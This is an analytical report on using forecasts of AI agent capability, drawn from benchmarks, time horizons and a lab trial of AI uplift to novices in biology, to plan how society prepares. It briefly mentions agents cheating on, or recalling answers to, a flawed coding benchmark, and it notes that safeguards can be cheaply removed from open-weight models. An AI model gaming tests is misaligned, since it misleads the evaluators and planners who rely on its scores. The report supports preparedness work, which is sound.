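# Using forecasts of AI agent capabilities to plan society's preparations

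## What agent forecasts are and what planners need from them

An agent forecast is an estimate of how well AI agents will do some kind of work by a given date, or of when they will reach a given level of skill at it. The work might be repairing software, finding security flaws or running machine-learning experiments. AI companies use such forecasts to judge when a new model will need stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Governments and the operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power grids, mostly want to know how much time they have to prepare.

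### Agents, benchmarks and scores

An AI agent is a language model with tools and surrounding software, called a scaffold, that let it carry out a task of many steps by itself. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who forecast agents' scores in software repair, cyber security and machine-learning research, built a deliberately simple scaffold that gives the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The model reasons about its next move, calls a tool and reads the output, then repeats these steps until it submits an answer or reaches a cap of 50 messages or 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When the conversation grows too long for the model to process, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages, except for the instructions.

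Researchers score agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes or, if it tries one task many times, the share of attempts that succeed.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users or developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent has to change the project's code to fix each problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that software developers screened out tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests before OpenAI released the benchmark with the original SWE-bench team.

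Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the player has to find hidden information or get past a defence. It is meant to represent real cyber security work.

RE-Bench consists of tasks in machine-learning research engineering, the technical work of building and improving AI models. A score of 1 represents the level of human experts, not the completion of every task, and an agent can score higher than 1.

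Each SWE-bench task is based on a problem that the project's developers have already fixed, and it comes with two groups of automatic tests. Tests in the first group failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, and they check that a repair has not broken something else. The agent sees neither group, and its edit counts as a success only if it passes every test in both. An agent with a success rate of 60% has passed all the tests on 300 of the 500 problems.

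An agent's edit to a software project can pass the benchmark's automatic tests and still not be good enough for the project's maintainers to accept. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, which account for 95 of its 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed agents' edits that the automatic grader had passed, and would have declined to accept many of them.

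A success rate also stops being informative once agents complete nearly everything on the benchmark. The time horizon has no such ceiling in principle. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with over 100 contributing experts, reports that on software development tasks the most capable systems had a 50% horizon of just over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. These are the times a person would need, and the agent may take far more or far less. The figures come from evidence published before December 2025, when horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months, so they illustrate the measure but are a poor guide to current agents.

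### One model, several scores

With their simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues got Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. OpenAI reports that its GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection from the original benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a running record of scores from its own tests, *SWE-bench Verified*. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, ran key models again and also saw their performance improve significantly.

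Elicitation is the effort put into scaffold, prompts and computing time to get a model's best performance. The best scaffolds usually give a model more computing time per task and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, for instance through separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing a test and trying again. Repeated attempts alone can raise a score substantially. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a test can identify a correct solution. The chance of success within three attempts is then 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Real gains are smaller, since a model tends to fail the same problem in the same way and tests do not catch every bad repair, but the example shows how a score can double without any change to the model.

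How a model should be tested depends on what the score is for. Anyone comparing two models should hold the scaffold fixed, and SWE-bench has a "Bash Only" ranking for this purpose, separate from its open leaderboard, where any system can compete. Anyone worried about what an attacker could do with a model needs the score under the best elicitation available, and even that is a lower bound, because somebody may later build a better scaffold. For the same reason, a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Bengio and colleagues point out that performance depends heavily on the prompt and the test examples, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task.

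### What preparedness consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps that lead to harm from AI: somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Capability-modifying measures act on the first two steps by changing which capabilities exist or who can get access to them. Adaptive measures take those two steps as given and reduce the damage from the later ones. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building for a warmer world.

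Their running example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, messages tailored to one victim, to get into a company's files. The developer could take capability-modifying measures, which here means training the model to refuse such requests or restricting access to it. The company can take adaptive measures, such as making its employees' contact details harder to find, training them to recognise the emails, and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot rely on what he has stolen.

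Bernardi and colleagues want both kinds of measure, but they expect the capability-modifying kind to weaken with time. In 2020 the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, according to one estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability has to cover more developers, and smaller ones, every year. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model if they have its parameters. Restrictions also hinder good uses. A filter on virology, for example, obstructs students and vaccine researchers as well as would-be bioterrorists.

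That is a good argument that adaptation is necessary, but it is much less certain that adaptation will be sufficient. Bernardi and colleagues offer their list of measures as an aid to brainstorming and make no claims about the merits of particular measures. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI risks.

What a measure looks like depends on who has to take it:

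- An AI company can release a model in stages, first to a few users and then more widely. Staged release is capability-modifying, since it acts on spread, and its main benefit to everyone else is time to adapt.
- A government can set up a reporting system for AI incidents, with protection for whistleblowers, so that early harms come to light while they are still small.
- The operator of a power grid or a hospital can keep backups offline and practise restoring its systems from them, so that an attack costs hours or days of service and no ransom.

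The operator's backups would also help against ordinary criminals. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a short statement from the US research institute's centre on advanced AI, uses the term "no regret" for investments that benefit a society whether or not a new risk materialises. A planner can begin with no-regret measures today, without a forecast, because they are worth their cost whether the capability comes early, late or not at all. Forecasts are useful for the expensive measures that make sense only if the capability arrives.

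### The planner's chain of questions

For those measures a planner has five questions to answer, each of which depends on the ones before it or feeds the last:

1. What capability matters?
2. When will it come?
3. Who will have it, and when?
4. How long does protection take?
5. When must work start?

A water company may worry about agents breaking into its pumping controls. The capability that matters to it is something like finding and exploiting a flaw in its remote-access software without expert help. No benchmark measures exactly that. Cybench is the closest of the three above, and the company has to decide what score on it would be cause for concern.

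Forecasts of benchmark scores can help with the second question, but they usually cover frontier models, the most capable at the time. The water company's likely attackers may not have access to those, and may have to wait until the capability reaches cheaper models or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period when a dangerous capability is known but not yet widely available the adaptation buffer. The same capability therefore becomes available to different kinds of users at different times.

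Preparation time, the time from deciding on a protective measure to having it in working order, has very little to do with AI. It depends on budgets, suppliers, staff and how often the pumps can stop for maintenance, and the company's engineers know more about it than any forecaster. To answer the last question, the company subtracts the preparation time from the date on which it needs the protection, which gives the latest date for a decision. If that date has passed, the company needs a quicker measure, or somebody has to slow the spread. If it is years away, the company can wait for better information.

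Evidence about an AI model gets firmer over time, but waiting for it leaves planners less time to act. Bernardi and colleagues describe what can be known at each stage. Before a model exists, reports of large training runs give early signs of what is coming. Before its release, testers can look for dangerous capabilities. After release come data on how people use it, and finally reports of incidents. As an example of acting on early evidence, they cite DARPA and ARPA-H, the US government's research agencies for defence and health, which invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattack in anticipation of AI systems that find security flaws. RAND reports a common finding among its researchers that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before the crisis does. It does not say how long, and a general figure would be of little use because preparation time varies so much between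 measures.

### Two directions of error

A forecast is too conservative if the capability turns out higher, or comes earlier, than the forecaster expected, and too optimistic if it turns out lower or comes later. Suppose a forecaster expects agents to score 60% in January and they score 75%. The forecast was too conservative about the score. If scores had been rising, it was also too late about the date, because agents must have passed 60% before January.

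"Conservative" can mean opposite things to forecasters and to people who work on risk. Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecasts might be "too conservative", meaning too low, because they leave out recent gains from letting models compute for longer. In risk work, the word often describes an estimate that errs on the side of assuming trouble. When OpenAI screened the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, three developers rated the flaws in each task, and OpenAI "conservatively" used the harshest rating, knowing that this would throw out some sound tasks. A safety engineer's conservative estimate of an agent's hacking ability would therefore be high, while a forecaster's would be low. "Optimistic" causes similar trouble, because an optimistic forecast of agents' hacking ability is bad news for a water company they might be used to attack.

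If a forecast predicts a capability too late, protections will not be ready when an attack comes. If it predicts the capability too early, planners spend money before they need to, possibly on protections that do not fit the threat that eventually appears. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed.

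An accurate forecast of a benchmark score can also mislead planners if the score misrepresents what agents can do. Weak elicitation and unfair tests make scores too low. With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the screened version, SWE-bench Verified, partly because the screened version has fewer long tasks but also because impossible tasks had been removed. Contamination makes scores too high, because models that saw the benchmark's problems in training can answer from memory. By February 2026 OpenAI considered SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. That month, a better scaffold from Epoch AI was also raising scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI now labels "Flawed". A ten-point rise on the benchmark in early 2026 could therefore have come from better models, better scaffolds or remembered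 answers, and only the first two would have made an agent more capable outside the test.

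## Choosing a capability and a success rate that bear on the decision

The water company does better to start from a decision it faces. It cannot plan around a forecast of "AI hacking ability", because nothing it could buy or build depends on something that broad. Suppose it is considering whether to separate its pumping controls from its office network, which would take about a year and use most of its security budget. It then needs a forecast of the AI capability that would make the separation necessary.

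### Working backwards from the harm

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which Carter Musheno wrote for the think tank CSIS, uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, equipment and access. AI may add rungs, and the risk depends on which ones are still missing afterwards. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for a novice, who still lacks centrifuges, but it might help a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

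For the water company, working backwards takes four steps:

1. Name the harm and who would cause it. The company might choose an outage of more than a day, caused by a criminal gang that has money but no specialist in industrial controls.
2. List what the gang has to do. It must get into the office network, find a way from there to the pumping controls, work out how to stop the pumps, and keep them stopped while staff try to run them by hand.
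3. Find the point at which the gang gets stuck today. If it can buy stolen passwords, getting into the office network is no obstacle, but crossing to the controls may be.
4. Choose a test that measures this ability, and compare what the gang could do with an agent and without one.

The answer may change the choice of test. Cybench's separate puzzles are only loosely related to crossing a network, while the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks are a closer match. CSIS also wants evaluators to record which human interventions and physical constraints remain, and whether the same capability helps the defence. At the water company, staff could still open a valve by hand, whatever a language model can do. The company could also use an agent to find a route through the network from the office to the pumps before an attacker does.

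Agents may be able to do each step of a job but fail to complete the whole job. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning how to assemble pieces of DNA, frontier models handled many of the individual steps but did not reliably combine them into a plan that a laboratory could carry out. Failed plans typically looked complete and well argued, and only someone who already knew the experiment could see the mistake. If a harm requires completing the whole job, high scores on the separate steps are at most an early sign that agents could cause it.

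Planners can also confuse a capability with its effect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction, cite a survey of AI researchers. The median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An education ministry that took the first date as the end of paid work would plan for it 69 years too early by the survey's own estimate. Sarma and colleagues also think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare probability how their own choices would change it. They recommend conditional questions, so the water company could ask how much later gangs would have the capability if developers of open-weight models held back their releases.

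Even on the right test, scores may be impossible to forecast. A forecaster needs scores from several generations of models, obtained with comparable elicitation, and those scores must still have room to rise. A test written for one company's pumps has no such history, so the company will often have to use the closest public benchmark and record what it leaves out.

### How often the agent has to succeed

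An attacker who can retry for a few dollars and see immediately whether he got in needs only one success. An agent with success rate p has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once in n independent attempts. At a 20% success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

A hospital that lets an agent update medication records without supervision needs a high success rate, because a single wrong entry can hurt a patient. If a job has n steps and the agent independently gets each one right with probability p, it finishes without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a hundred-step job without an error about 37% of the time.

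| Success rate per attempt or step | At least one success in 10 attempts | No error in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | practically 0% |
| 20% | 89% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | practically 0% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 37% |
| 99.9% | practically 100% | 90% |
| 99.99% | practically 100% | 99% |

An agent that succeeds 7% of the time is already dangerous to the water company if it can easily try many times, so a forecast of when agents will reach 50% would give too late a date for the danger. The hospital needs a success rate of about 99.99% per step unless a pharmacist checks every entry. With that check, a much lower rate may be enough, provided the agent saves more time than the checking takes.

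Both formulas assume independence, meaning that the result of one attempt or step does not change the odds of the next, which is seldom quite true. A 20% success rate could mean that an agent always breaks into one system in five and never into the other four, so ten attempts on one of those four would all fail. Failed attempts may also alert the defenders. But a gang that does not care which company it hits can spread its ten attempts over ten companies, which makes the attempts closer to independent. A regulator responsible for hundreds of water companies should therefore worry at a lower success rate than any single company would.

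For long jobs, by contrast, the estimated success rate is too low. If mistakes cluster in a few runs, more than 37% of the hundred-step jobs will finish without any. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will complete even more of them successfully.

The choice of success rate also makes a large difference to time horizons. On METR's older task suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR reads both figures off one curve, which relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Extending that curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR's tasks cannot support a literal estimate that far out, but a hospital that planned around the nearly five-hour figure would be badly misled.

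Very high success rates are also hard to demonstrate. An evaluator who sees no failure in 300 independent attempts can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. To show a failure rate below 0.01% with the same confidence, the evaluator would need 30,000 attempts without a failure, and would need to be sure that errors in the test are rarer than the agent's failures.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

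SWE-bench Verified fell well short of that. The best score on it rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% between August 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark. It ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers then independently reviewed each one.

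They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests passed only repairs written in a particular way. One test, for instance, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three. The other seven had miscellaneous defects. On problems like these, an agent gains little from having ten attempts instead of one, however capable it is.

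The audit also implies a ceiling of about 84% on the whole benchmark for an agent that had never seen the answers, if no legitimate repair could pass any of the 82 faulty problems. The real ceiling could be a little higher, because some of the 82 may be merely very difficult, or lower, because the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may contain faults too. Still, the best score was already within a few points of 84%. A forecaster who took the slow rise from 74.9% to 80.9% as a sign that models were stalling would have mistaken a limit of the benchmark for a limit of the models. A forecaster who predicted 95% would largely have been predicting that agents would cheat or recall answers they had already seen.

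OpenAI had reason to suspect that its GPT-5.2 had memorized some solutions, because the model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, across 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. Google's model could recite such details when given only a problem's identification number.

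Moving to a new benchmark helps for a while. In the same audit, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in the successor, SWE-bench Pro. But frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it in a similar way. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate (scores approach the maximum) within two years of release.

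A planner who looks three years ahead should therefore expect the benchmark to stop being useful within that time. It helps to define the target as a piece of work, such as "repairs that the project's maintainers would accept", and to treat the benchmark as the current way of measuring it. Whoever replaces the benchmark should run the same models on both the old and new versions for a time, so that planners can join the two series of scores. Sarma and colleagues also recommend tasks that developers never see and sets of questions that change every month.

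### A laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Biology offers the best check so far on how well test scores predict real effects. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Later studies found that AI also helped novices with tasks on a computer. In one, which the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. In another, which CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus.

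Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial that, unlike the work above, required participants to do hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave each of them four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

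The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

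The main measure, fixed before the trial began, was whether participants completed all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). None of the individual tasks showed a statistically significant difference either, although people with AI did better on four of the five. The gap was widest in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was larger and statistically significant (79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it).

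So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. After seeing the results, they therefore fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are compatible with some harm, no effect or a large benefit, though probably not a tripling of the success rate. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

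The one exception was the last stage of cloning, which only 12 of the 77 people with AI completed. AI help was most visible in cell culture, which 53 of them completed, but more than half of the novices could manage that step without AI. AI did not get more people through the cloning stage, which stopped most of them. When one step blocks a chain, improving the others does little for the result, so the planner has to identify the blocking step before choosing a test.

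Hong and colleagues suggest that strong test scores translated into so little because novices could not recognise a wrong answer or did not know what to ask next, whereas the benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical language. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two-fifths of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. Heavier users of the models did no better in cell culture than lighter users, which counts against the idea that participants just needed to ask more often.

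The models also gave bad advice, which mattered more than the first analysis indicated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who had requested cloning materials as having asked for the right ones, but many of them had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. By their final attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces and another four were using the wrong assembly method.

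That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did (41%, compared with 21% of all 56). The 41% may overstate the novices' bench skill, since people who chose the right materials may also have been better at lab work. But choosing the pieces is purely a computer task, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. If they are right, part of what looked like a lack of laboratory skill was a weakness of the models, and that weakness has been shrinking. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues more generally that biosecurity professionals rely too much on lab inexperience as a barrier. The cell culture result gives this argument some support, because Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be difficult for people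 without hands-on training.

Experts did not anticipate the trial's outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% would with it. The virologists' median forecasts, 30% and 40%, were further off than any other group's.

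The same forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the result, they lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. These are opinions about a rare event and nobody can check them yet, but they are estimates of how much a laboratory result would change the risk of harm. In the forecasters' view, a fivefold effect in the laboratory would raise that risk to roughly double their original estimate.

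The median forecast was that 7% of novices would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. Nobody appears to have published such a repeat by early November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer but much smaller comparison, in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's own model or an existing one. They did no laboratory work, and Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. The 2025 trial therefore remains the best evidence of what novices can do in the laboratory, but it used models that are now more than a year old. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder. It included no experts, who might gain more from AI because they can tell when it is wrong.

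In 2025, before the trial's results came out, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. High scores on virology tests influenced such decisions. The trial does not show that the companies were wrong, because it could not exclude a substantial effect and the precaution also had to cover models that did not yet exist. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials about every six months, and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed. The 2025 trial ended in August and its results came out the following February, so even with a trial every six months, the evidence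 would usually be about the previous generation of models.

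## How a forecast date and its range are produced

Once a planner has chosen a benchmark and a success rate, forecasters usually derive a date and a range from past scores. They fit a curve to the scores, extend it until it crosses the chosen level, and then vary the data to see how much the crossing date changes. Expert panels and models of the research process also produce dates, which sometimes differ from the fitted one by years.

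### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues, who published their forecasts in February 2025, predict a benchmark score from a date alone. They first use the date to predict a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which serves as a general measure of ability, and then use that rating to predict the benchmark score. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The ratings work as in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

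For the first step they take only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model outscores, and draw a straight line through their ratings:

Elo = a × date + b

For the second step they fit an S-shaped curve from Elo to the benchmark score:

score = σ(k × Elo + m), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

The fit gives the numbers a, b, k and m. In the second step, Pimpale and colleagues use every model they have scores for, because they expect models of equal general ability to get the same score, whether or not those models were at the frontier. To forecast a score, they put a future date into the first formula and the resulting Elo into the second. To forecast when agents will reach a given score, they use the second formula to find the matching Elo, then the first to find the date.

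The S-curve keeps the score between 0 and 100%. It is steepest at 50% and flattens towards both ends. Scores on RE-Bench can exceed 1, so its curve levels off at 1.67, the average of the highest scores that the benchmark's creators thought achievable on its tasks.

The result is easier to handle in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of successes divided by the share of failures. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% has log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Putting the first formula into the second gives

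ln(score / (1 − score)) = (k × a) × date + (k × b + m)

which is a straight line in time. Fitting the score directly against the date would give a curve of exactly the same shape. The detour through Elo pays off because it lets the forecasters use more data. The straight line can include frontier models that nobody has run on the benchmark, and the S-curve can include models that were never at the frontier.

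Elo is a rough measure of an agent's ability, though. In Pimpale and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same rating (1285 and 1284) but scored 21% and 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold. GPT-4o mini, rated only 11 points below GPT-4o, scored 8%. The ratings come from visitors to a chat website, who vote on answers to their own questions, and few of those questions resemble repairing a large software project. A rating is also meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, so a forecast Elo for 2027 describes how a model would rank among those of early 2025.

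### Six methods on past data

Pimpale and colleagues compared this method with five others. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it, then predicts the benchmark score directly, through Elo, or through a measure called PC-1. PC-1 is the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. In earlier research it captured around 80% of the variance.

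They tested all six methods by backtesting, which means forecasting scores that are already known while using only older data. They used 38 language models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each method on the first group and predicted the second. Then they fitted on the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They measured error as the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses extra weight. For the full methods, they counted only misses on frontier models.

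| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

An error of 0.095 means a typical miss of 9.5 percentage points. The route from release date through PC-1 did best, but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for their forecasts because almost every public frontier model has an Arena rating, while many lack scores on some of the benchmarks that PC-1 requires. They chose release date over computing power as the starting point because companies no longer disclose how much computing power they used for most frontier models.

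The forecasters also tested the S-curve alone by giving it each model's real Elo, and it still missed by 0.080. That figure is only roughly comparable with 0.095, because this test covered all models and not just the frontier. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the error comes from predicting a particular benchmark score from general ability, and less from predicting how fast general ability will grow.

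The backtest is weak evidence that forecasts about agents can be trusted. It contains few frontier models, so the difference between 0.082 and 0.095 may be chance. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, whereas the forecasts extend two years or more. None of the six benchmarks involves an agent. At least one value in the data is also suspicious. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1% on difficult mathematics and its predecessor scored 38%, which looks more like a scoring error than a loss of ability.

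### The forecasts and their ranges

Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models with their simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and METR gave them RE-Bench scores for eight models. They fitted the low-elicitation forecast to these results only. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added results from public leaderboards, though RE-Bench had no public results with strong elicitation. The high-elicitation forecast reflects what the best agents achieve, but it mixes many scaffolds, so part of its rise comes from better scaffolds.

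| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Threshold | Forecast date for threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | low | 54% | 90% | January 2028 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | high | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | low | 55% | 90% | June 2027 | – |
| Cybench | high | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
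| RE-Bench | low | 0.73 | 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The 90% threshold is an arbitrary mark of strong performance, while a score of 1 on RE-Bench is the level of human experts. The S-curve for SWE-bench Verified assumes that a good enough agent would reach 100%, but OpenAI's later audit implies a ceiling of about 84%, which is below the threshold and was not known in February 2025.

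The intervals come from a bootstrap. The forecasters draw a new data set at random from the existing one, with replacement, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the curves again and note when the new forecast crosses the threshold. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting dates form the interval. If one or two models determine the slope, the dates vary widely. This is probably why the RE-Bench interval, which is based on only eight models, is nearly eight years long.

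All the intervals extend further after the central date than before it. For SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, the interval starts 5 months before the central date and ends 18 months after it. Some of this asymmetry comes from dividing the remaining distance by the rate of progress. Suppose agents need another 100 Elo points and gain 100 a year, which gives a forecast of 12 months. Gaining 150 a year would bring the date forward by 4 months, while gaining 50 a year would push it back by 12. Planners therefore can't infer from the longer late side alone that anyone has found reasons to expect delay.

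The low-elicitation forecasts also extrapolate well beyond the data. With the simple scaffold, no model scored above 20% on Cybench or above 35% on SWE-bench Verified, so the upper half of each S-curve comes from the assumed formula rather than from observed scores.

### From percentage points to months

A planner can use log-odds to convert a possible ten-point error in a forecast score into months. On the low-elicitation line for SWE-bench Verified, the score rises from 54% in January 2026 (log-odds 0.16) to 90% in January 2028 (log-odds 2.20). The log-odds therefore rise by 2.04 in 24 months, or about 0.085 a month.

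Now suppose agents score 64% in January 2026, ten points above the forecast. The log-odds of 64% are 0.58, which is 0.415 above the log-odds of the forecast score. Dividing by the monthly rise of 0.085 gives 4.9 months, so the forecast date for a score of 64% was about five months too late.

A ten-point difference represents much more time near the top of the curve. Going from 85% to 95% is a rise of 1.21 in log-odds, which takes about 14 months on the same line. The time also depends on the slope. Cybench's low-elicitation line climbs faster, at about 0.117 a month, so a score that is ten points low at 55% is only three and a half months behind.

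By this conversion, the backtest error of 9.5 points corresponds to four to five months at 54%. The choice between low and high elicitation moves the 90% date by 22 months. A company worried about well-equipped attackers would gain more from finding out which elicitation level applies to those attackers than from a better curve.

These conversions are approximate. The 90% dates come from the bootstrap, so they may not lie exactly on the line that gives 54%. The calculation also assumes the slope is correct. If the forecast was low because agents are improving faster than the slope implies, the five-month difference will grow.

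### Extrapolating the time horizon

Time horizons put short and long tasks on one scale, so a forecaster can track progress across many generations of models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method, using 170 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take 30 hours.

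Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts at these tasks. On the longer ones only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and only successful attempts count towards a task's length. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. They then ran each agent about eight times on every task and fitted this curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The number β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives h/t = 4^(1/β), so the ratio between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons depends only on β. In the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was almost eleven times shorter.

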